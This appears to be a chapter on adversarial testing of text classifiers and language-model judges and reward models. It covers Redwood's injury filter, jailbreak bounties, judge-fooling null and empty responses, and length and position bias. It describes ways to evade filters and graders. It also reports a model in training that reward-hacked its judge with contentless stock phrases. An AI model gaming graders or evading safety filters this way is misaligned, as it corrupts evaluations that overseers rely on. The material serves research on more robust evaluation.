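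The testers therefore have to write the scoring rule before they label the adversarial answers. Otherwise they could decide what counts as an error after seeing which answers the grader accepted. The rule also has to cover ambiguous answers. For example, GPT-4 accepted "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease bronchiectasis" when the expected answer was "bronchiectasis". A patient can have both diseases, so a marker might read this as a guess between two diagnoses or as a fuller description of one patient.

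*An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) describes how the NBME scored genuine answers. Three physicians read a sample of answers to 100 former multiple-choice questions and discarded 29 questions as too ambiguous without the options. This left 71, apparently the same ones that Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues used. The physicians then wrote scoring rules for each question, and four other clinicians applied them independently. All four agreed on 90% of the distinct answers, and the physicians decided the scores for the rest.

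The simulated answers did not go through this procedure. It would have helped most with mixed answers, where the correct label depends on whether the additional diagnosis contradicts the right one, adds to it or merely repeats it. For example, both names in "Guillain-Barré syndrome, acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" are on the NBME's list of correct answers, but a grader that has learned to reject lists might reject the answer because it looks like two guesses. The study did not test any answers of this kind.

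## People paid to find a classifier's mistakes

The NBME researchers generated their simulated answers themselves, so they tested only the tricks they had thought of. Paying people to attack a classifier brings in other people's ideas. These paid writers change a text, check the classifier's output and try again. The designers then retrain the classifier on the texts that fooled it, and the writers start another round.

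Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid people to find mistakes in a classifier that flags injuries in stories. It wanted to know whether repeatedly attacking and retraining a classifier could make it reliable enough for uses where a single failure would be catastrophic. Redwood used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes because people can recognise them without special training.

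### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. A language model read three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The classifier, a version of DeBERTa, estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced an injury, and the filter discarded the sentence if the estimate was too high. An injury counted if it was at least as serious as a bruise or a cut and was either new or worse than the first three sentences suggested. Illness and death also counted.

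Discarding a harmless sentence, a false reject, matters little here because the language model can write another. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore discard any sentence with an estimated probability of harm above about 0.2%. This threw out roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. An exam grader with the same setting would fail roughly a quarter of the good answers.

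### Three rounds of attack

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled extracts, about 10% of which described an injury. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote extracts on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit an extract once its score fell below 5% and they believed it still described an injury. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases the classifier accepted.

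For the third round, the researchers gave the contractors two tools. One highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. The other offered replacements for any word the contractor clicked on, sorted by how far each would lower the score. A language model supplied the replacements, so they fitted the sentence. This method resembles the spammer's search for good words, except that a person decides whether the original label is still correct for the altered text.

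| Source of adversarial extracts | Added to the training data | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without tools | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with tools | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column gives the labels that people assigned afterwards. In many of the supposed successes, the extract no longer described an injury or never had, so these were not false accepts.

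Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary extract for every adversarial one they added. All the classifiers had the same amount of training data, so the later ones could not do better merely by having more.

### Minutes per mistake

The first classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious extracts in a set of 100,033 new extracts from ordinary stories. From this, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 0.003% of the sentences passing the filter would contain an injury. The classifier trained on all three kinds of attack also missed two, and the estimate was 0.002%. The margins of error are far larger than the difference between the two estimates, so this test could not show whether retraining had helped.

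Someone reading filtered sentences at random would have to check about 33,000 to find one injury, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds each. A contractor with the tools found a false accept every 13 minutes. The figures differ because the contractor was looking for failures rather than reading whatever sentences the language model happened to write.

Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness mainly by the contractors' average time per successful attack, which is their total working time divided by the number of successes. They randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier each day, without revealing which one, and tracked working time over 14 days. Other people checked that the submitted extracts were injurious.

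| Classifier | Minutes per success with tools | Minutes per success without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 | 20 |
| After all three rounds | 26 | 44 |

Retraining roughly doubled the time needed to find a mistake either way, although the 44-minute estimate is uncertain (95% interval: 31 to 67 minutes). This would discourage someone willing to spend 15 minutes, but not someone willing to spend several hours.

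An error rate on stored attacks would have been harder to interpret because the web page accepted only extracts that fooled the classifier, so every classifier has an error rate of 100% on the attacks collected against it. Comparisons between classifiers are more useful. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks on earlier ones, while attacks on the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Retraining therefore removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

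### Redwood's correction

Later in 2022 Ziegler, under the username dmz, published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which says that the tone of Redwood's original blog post had been too positive. The project had aimed for a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and it fell well short. Retraining had neither reduced the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tools to write, in about 40 minutes, an unmistakable injury that the classifier passed.

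Most of the contractors' examples were much milder, with an injury that was only implied or had happened earlier in the story. dmz blames the instructions, which had contractors push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. So they worked close to the border of the definition, and the classifier had few blatant failures to learn from. This complicates one of the paper's more encouraging findings, that attacks on the retrained classifiers were somewhat less egregious. That finding came from one researcher, who rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

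The researchers had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tools, so contractors could keep using the same tactics. And dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier detecting signs of the contractors' edits. If so, adversarial training had taught it a new shortcut feature.

A follow-up test suggests the classifier had learned little about the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. Any protection it gained must have come from small changes in scores, which mattered only because the filter's threshold was so low.

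These disappointing results don't prove that the method can't work. The classifier was small even for 2022 and was trained on only a few thousand tool-assisted examples, and dmz thinks the design choices could explain the results.

### Attack cost in newer systems

Developers of language models now use similar measures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a bounty programme, people looked for a single technique that would get the system to answer ten forbidden questions. The paper estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This total measures the effort spent attacking the system, and it must be divided by the number of successes before it can be compared with Redwood's minutes.

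*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures effort by counting queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since the others might have been using the system for reasons other than attacking it. Because a guarded model may give a vague or partial answer, the paper counts an attack as successful if the answer earns at least half the score of an answer from the model without safeguards.

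*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports both attempts and successes. It tests whether a language model, rather than a classifier, follows higher-priority instructions when other text conflicts with them. The attackers were 127 remote workers, who refined their attacks as they went.

| Target | Attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
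| GPT-5-Mini after retraining | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained model with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The number of attempts alone would be a misleading measure of the effort needed to break a model. Although the monitored model was harder to break, the workers made fewer attempts against it than against the unmonitored one, presumably because they gave up sooner. A useful measure of effort has to include failed attacks.

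### Do attacks make better training data?

Attacks that reveal a classifier's weaknesses are not always the best examples to train it on. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Their workers wrote new questions, whereas workers in the film-review study, which Kaushik also led, revised existing texts.

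Each worker read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the passage. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. All workers received 75 cents for five questions, and those in the first two groups received another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, which doubled their pay if all five did.

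The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, covering the same passages in the same proportions. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, they put those three in the first set, three random questions from the same adversarial group in the second, and three ordinary questions in the third.

The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. Other researchers had collected the questions in the first test by having people try to fool BERT. DROP is also adversarial, but the last three tests are not.

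| Training questions | Questions written against BERT | DROP | BioASQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 30.2 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 31.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 65.4 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary | 20.0 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 66.4 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the adversarial tests and worsened them on the others. The same was broadly true for the other models. When BERT itself was trained, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside tests, by more than ten points on six of those nine.

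The successful attacks also made worse training data than a random selection from the same writers. This is evidence against the common practice of keeping only the examples that fooled the model, which distorts the mix of questions. In the validation sets, 148 of the 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided asking for them. Training data made up only of successful attacks therefore contains few questions of this ordinary kind.

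### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked what would happen if the attacks continued. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from a paragraph, and a model predicted which.

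One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A second group tried to fool the original model in every round, and a third wrote sentences without a model. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. Experts wrote a separate test about the same paragraphs without using a model.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. It then levelled off, while the models trained on attacks kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. Even the attacks on the unchanging model eventually produced better training data than ordinary sentences.

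The attacks used a wider vocabulary and contained fewer clues to the label. A model given only the workers' sentences, without the paragraphs, predicted the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary sentences and 69.7% for attacks on the updated model. Gururangan and colleagues found the same kind of clue, called an annotation artifact, with fastText.

The attacks cost about twice as much per sentence. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run, since additional ordinary sentences would have helped little once progress had levelled off.

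These results are consistent with the question-answering experiment. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions for each passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended with nearly 700 sentences for each paragraph. A few attacks per text give a model a skewed sample of its task, but hundreds may cover most of what there is to learn. Ordinary sentences led early on, which fits this explanation.

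The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues found the advantage only on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside tests, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the model they all started from. So repeated rounds worked for those paragraphs, but these results don't show that they would work more broadly at an affordable cost.

How much a strong-or-weak classifier gains from training on attacks therefore depends largely on how varied its inputs are. A short-answer grader that will mark the same ten questions for years is in much the same position as Wallace and colleagues' model. An essay scorer or a web filter must handle subjects that no attacker has written about, so replacing ordinary training examples with a small set of attacks could easily do more harm than good.

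### Choosing the attackers and what they see

None of these studies varied only the number of writers, so we have no good basis for recommending a number. Variety in how writers search seems to matter more. Redwood's researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they searched in different ways. Frequent retraining also forces writers to change their methods. In Wallace and colleagues' study, workers fooled the unchanging model at a fairly constant rate but fooled the updated one less and less often.

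Writers who get a bonus for any false accept produce borderline texts, so a designer who worries about serious failures should pay larger bonuses for more serious ones, as dmz recommends.

Redwood's tools used information from inside the classifier and shortened an attack on the final version from 44 minutes to 26. This helps in collecting training data, because the same wages buy more examples. But the shorter time understates how long an attack would take an outsider who sees only the classifier's verdicts. The tools also favour attacks that swap single words, which may leave other weaknesses unexplored.

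Language models can now write some of the attacks. Redwood had tried to train one to do this but abandoned the attempt. The researchers had no automatic way to tell whether a text contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreement often came from a false alarm rather than a missed injury, and the texts were repetitive.

Rewriting an existing text is easier than inventing one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that word swaps suggested by a language model were much more readable than swaps chosen from the target's gradients alone, and still fooled the target. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) notes that such attacks used to require machine learning expertise, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to make a deceptive statement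 sound truthful. A tester who pays only human writers may therefore underestimate how well ordinary users can fool the classifier.

### Checking labels and keeping ordinary examples

The writer who profits from a mistake should not be the person who confirms it. Wallace and colleagues had at least three other workers label every sentence without seeing the intended answer. They kept a sentence if all three workers agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. This removed 37% of the attacks on the updated model and 30% of the ordinary sentences. Kaushik and colleagues checked about a fifth of their questions and discarded all of a worker's output if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong.

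Adversarial texts need more checking than ordinary ones because they tend to fall near the border of the definition. Redwood's labellers disagreed about 0.39% of ordinary extracts and 10.2% of adversarial ones, and a more trusted person settled those cases. Deleting disputed texts takes less work, but it also removes some of the hard cases that the attackers were supposed to find.

Ordinary examples need to stay in the training data. They still made up about 89% of Redwood's training set after all three rounds, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary stories. In the question-answering experiment, RoBERTa scored 65.3 on SQuAD and 46.7 on TriviaQA when trained on the random selection of attacks plus 23,100 older questions, compared with 66.6 and 48.0 when trained on ordinary questions plus the same older ones. The model trained with attacks still did clearly better on the adversarial test,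 scoring 35.7 against 26.6.

A designer can also set the balance directly. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a detector on ordinary examples and on language-model paraphrases of malicious instructions, using

total loss = α × loss on attacks + (1 − α) × loss on ordinary examples

α ranges from 0, where only the ordinary examples have any influence, to 1, where only the attacks do. The best value depends on how much accuracy on ordinary text the designer is willing to give up, so choosing it requires examples of both kinds.

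The attackers should also write strong responses, because if everything they write is weak, the classifier can learn to reject their style. Redwood got some harmless extracts from its contractors by accident, because many of their attacks contained no injury.

### A fresh test for every round

A retrained classifier may have learned the tactics used in earlier rounds, so measuring progress requires new attacks on each new version. Preferably, some of these attacks should come from writers whose work is never used for training, to serve as a held-out test.

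The designers also need a fixed test that no attacker has influenced, so that they notice if ordinary performance falls. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026), which repeatedly retrains a detector on generated attacks, sets its evaluation examples aside before any generation begins. Otherwise, a paraphrase of a test example can end up in the training data unnoticed. After training, Redwood found 15 rewritten versions of its validation extracts among its training examples. These were too few to affect the results, but a programme that generates thousands of variations every round could let in far more.

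## Language models as graders

A grader that reads words in context can tell "Ice is less dense than water" from "Water is less dense than ice", so it avoids the only failure of word counting that retraining could not fix. It can still learn shortcut features, as the high scores for duplicated essays showed. Developers now use large language models as graders in two main ways.

### Judges and reward models

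A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to assess a response. The prompt may include a correct answer for comparison, or a second response, in which case the judge picks the better one. Judges are much cheaper than human raters, so developers often use them to compare language models.

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen as better and one rejected. If the chosen response scores c and the rejected one r, the usual loss is

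loss = −log(eᶜ ÷ (eᶜ + eʳ))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally and 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher. The method is logistic regression on the difference between their scores. A second language model then writes responses, and training makes the ones that the reward model scores highly more likely.

Both kinds of grader make strong-or-weak decisions. A judge that compares a response with a correct answer outputs yes or no, which can be converted to a reward of 1 or 0. When a grader compares two responses, each response's score is in effect the threshold for the other.

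A grader's false accepts do more damage in training than in an exam, because the model in training produces a great many responses and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model is like the spammer in Lowd and Meek's paper, who sends test messages to find out what the filter lets through, although here nobody intends an attack. The model can learn to write responses that fool the grader, which researchers call reward hacking.

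### Responses with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses unexpectedly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only stock phrases that normally introduce a solution. The judge kept marking these as correct, even though its prompt included the right answer.

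They then tested ten responses of this type on a range of judges. Some were blank spaces or punctuation marks, and others were opening phrases in various languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false accept. The questions came from five collections covering mathematics and general reasoning. The last column of the table shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a separate test of ordinary responses.

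| Judge | Average false accept rate | Highest false accept rate | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses gave no warning. Llama 3 70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but accepted empty responses six times as often.

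The failure looks like the one Ding and colleagues found with random letters, but the cause is probably different, since a blank space contains no letter pairs to earn credit. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. Perhaps, when the question was present, the judge had been solving the problem itself and approving its own solution, much as GPT-4 sometimes supplied the diagnosis missing from a medical answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because on one set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

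Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%, so the combination was not a reliable defence.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing collection of 160,000 labelled responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it incorrect. After training on all 180,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% at worst.

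Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 ordinary labelled examples, which alone cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples mainly helped with the remaining weak spots, where the rate had been as high as 11.5%. The test was at least partly held out, because none of the ten responses appeared in the added data and a punctuation mark is quite unlike an opening sentence. The added examples also did little harm to ordinary grading. With them, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version.

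All of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are not evidence about current models, although *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, still quotes them. The review also describes a stronger attack, which searches a judge's own likely outputs for text that gets responses accepted. This attack produced false accept rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to a response produced false accept rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen or Gemma. Some graders more often make the opposite error of rejecting correct responses. One reward model for mathematics rejected 39.2% of the correct responses in its test but accepted only 2.0% of the incorrect ones.

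### A response that imitates the prompt

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model", a program that gave the same response to every question and beat real language models on three automatic benchmarks. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared each response with one from a reference model.

Constant responses containing only self-praise won less than 1% of these comparisons. A constant response that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt won 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Zheng and colleagues then used an automated search to find a string to put before that response, which raised the figure to 86.5%. The best verified result for a real model was 57.5%. On Arena-Hard-Auto the constant response scored 83.0, against 82.6 for the best real model, and on MT-Bench it scored 9.55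 out of 10, against 8.96. The search used questions from another public collection, so an attacker would not have needed the benchmarks' own questions.

Word counters don't have this weakness because they receive only the response. A language-model judge receives its instructions and the response as one continuous text, so it can mistake part of one for the other. A judge that follows instructions well may be easier to fool. With the smaller Llama 3 8B as judge, the handmade response won only 2.9% of comparisons, but the automated search raised this to 95.4%.

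Two obvious defences, keeping the judge's exact prompt secret and filtering responses by perplexity, failed. A response developed on paraphrases of the prompt, which would be all that was published, still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real prompt, with Llama 3 8B as judge. Zheng and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold high enough to pass every response from the reference model, and the handmade response passed too. Ding and colleagues' perplexity filter had been too strict.

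AlpacaEval had already adopted its length adjustment before this attack, and because the constant response was short, the adjustment raised its win rate above the unadjusted 76.9%. Arena-Hard now has a second version with 750 questions instead of 500, but new questions alone would not stop a response that works whatever the question is. A different judge might stop it, but that would need to be tested.

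### The preference for long responses

Length misled the first widely used language-model judges, as it had misled essay scorers and short-answer graders. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's responses under different prompts with its standard responses, which have a 50% win rate against themselves by definition. Asking the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

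Ravindran and Choi had suggested correcting essay scores for length, and AlpacaEval's adjustment is a correction of this kind. Dubois and colleagues use logistic regression to predict the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + question term

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ its standard deviation)

The number φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for a given model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives a model's corrected win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's rate then varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this could be chance (p = 0.07).

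Correcting for length can mislead when a longer response wins because it says more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared corrected win rates with human ones. People preferred GPT-4's concise responses in 10.8% of comparisons, while the uncorrected judge preferred them in 16.0% and the corrected judge in 35.2%. People preferred the detailed responses in 61.6% of comparisons, the uncorrected judge in 65.8% and the corrected judge in 54.1%. In both cases, the correction moved the win rate further from the human one. It can still improve a ranking of models, but it takes away credit that people thought the longer responses had earned.

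Reward models have a similar problem. Developers have tried balancing the lengths of responses in the training data, penalising long responses, and training separate outputs for quality and length so that they can discard the length output. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists these methods and describes another that trains on counterfactual revisions, as Kaushik and colleagues did with film reviews.

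*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows how a correction for length bias can seem to work when it doesn't. The correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all questions, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses compares responses to the same question. In those comparisons, the correction left three of four leading reward models with a stronger length preference than before on AlpacaEval, now in favour of short responses. On school arithmetic, it left all four with a stronger preference for long ones.

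Current judges no longer share a general preference for longer responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011 for every judge. The pairs of responses were ordinary ones, so the result doesn't show how deliberate padding would affect verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did test padding. Llama and two other judges preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

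The newest evidence comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026), which compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Padding the better of two responses made all five 2026 judges switch to the other one often enough to count as biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2024 judge, had favored padding. A correction that penalizes long responses could therefore make the newer judges less accurate.

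### Order, tone and citations

A judge that reads two responses together can prefer one because of its position. Word counters and most reward models can't, because they score each response separately. Lukassen and colleagues measured this effect by swapping the two responses and finding the percentage of verdicts that changed. They subtracted the percentage that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for the two 2024 judges and at most 6 for the 2026 ones.

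Other recent models do worse. Norman and colleagues measured how often each judge chose the first position and compared that share with one half. The gap was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most consistent judges when the researchers repeated the same test, so consistency is not evidence that a judge is right.

Tone and citations still affect the 2026 judges. On pairs of responses to mathematics and science questions, padding and emotional rewriting lowered the five judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. The judges also tended to reject the better response when Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to it.

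These look like the shortcut features of earlier classifiers, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, as one would expect if some had damaged the response. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people rate the rewrites.

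They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are language models that developers have converted to work more like traditional classifiers. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, but the order of the responses biased all eight. Conversion can also make a model easier to sway. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse response, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than when it was simply asked again, compared with 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it.

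### Which adversarial training carries over

Zhao and colleagues' retraining dealt with one kind of failure. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested how far training against one kind of attack protects against others. They group reward models with retrievers and rerankers, two parts of a search engine, because all three score a text against a query or prompt. A retriever converts the query and each passage into separate lists of numbers and scores the passage by how similar the lists are. A reranker then reads the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages.

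For all three, the main type of failure is that a bad text outscores a good one, meaning that an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected response beats the chosen one. Tamber and colleagues used five attacks:

- Letter and word edits insert, delete or swap letters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace words or parts of words using information from inside the scorer, so they require white-box access.
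- Language-model swaps use replacements that another language model considers likely in the context.
- Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text, and succeeds if the score rises at all.
- Query injection copies the query into an irrelevant passage, much as Edgenuity's pupils copied the question into the answer box. It was not used on reward models.

The first three attacks search for the best edits over up to 512 steps. Each step tries 256 altered versions and keeps the most successful.

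To train against edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = w × (s′ − s)² if s′ is greater than s, otherwise 0

Here s is the score of the original text, s′ the score of the altered one, and w the strength of the training. If an inserted sentence raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. Another method, PGD, slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word in the direction that does the most harm, and trains on the result. A further method penalises any difference in score between a text and its paraphrase. The combined method uses everything except paraphrases.

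The table shows results for a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, with medium-strength training. The middle four columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last column gives accuracy on ordinary pairs.

| Training | Letter and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
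| Letter and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Sentence injection | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training on edits gave some protection against gradient-guided swaps, and training on those swaps gave some protection against edits. Training on paraphrases helped little. No method stopped the language-model swaps, but the combined training raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. As in Redwood's project, the effort needed for an attack rose more clearly than its success rate fell.

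Protection carried over less well between edits and injected sentences in the search models. Training the reranker on edits raised the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training it on injected text cut that rate to 0.2%, but letter and word edits then succeeded 96.2% of the time, up from 94.2%. A designer who tests only one kind of attack could miss a weakness to the other.

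The success rates for edits depend on the assumption that a rejected response is still worse than the chosen one after hundreds of changes. That assumption is safe when the edits scramble letters, but a word swap that keeps the text fluent could occasionally correct a mistake.

Combined training had little effect on ordinary performance. The average score for search quality rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, while the reward model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Kaushik and colleagues found larger losses on ordinary questions when they replaced those questions with adversarial ones in training. The difference is probably due in part to Tamber and colleagues keeping all the ordinary examples and adding a penalty.

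The researchers also tested whether training with a sturdier reward model produces a better language model. There is room for improvement, since *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which 43% of a model's gain in reward disappeared when its responses were rephrased. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had received the combined training. The second copy changed less from the original Llama. Gemini 3 Flash, judging each pair of responses in both orders, preferred the second copy's in 46.1% of comparisons and the first's in 39.9%. Under a looser limit on how far the model could change, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. These gains are modest, and they may partly reflect the judge's own shortcuts, since it is also a language model.
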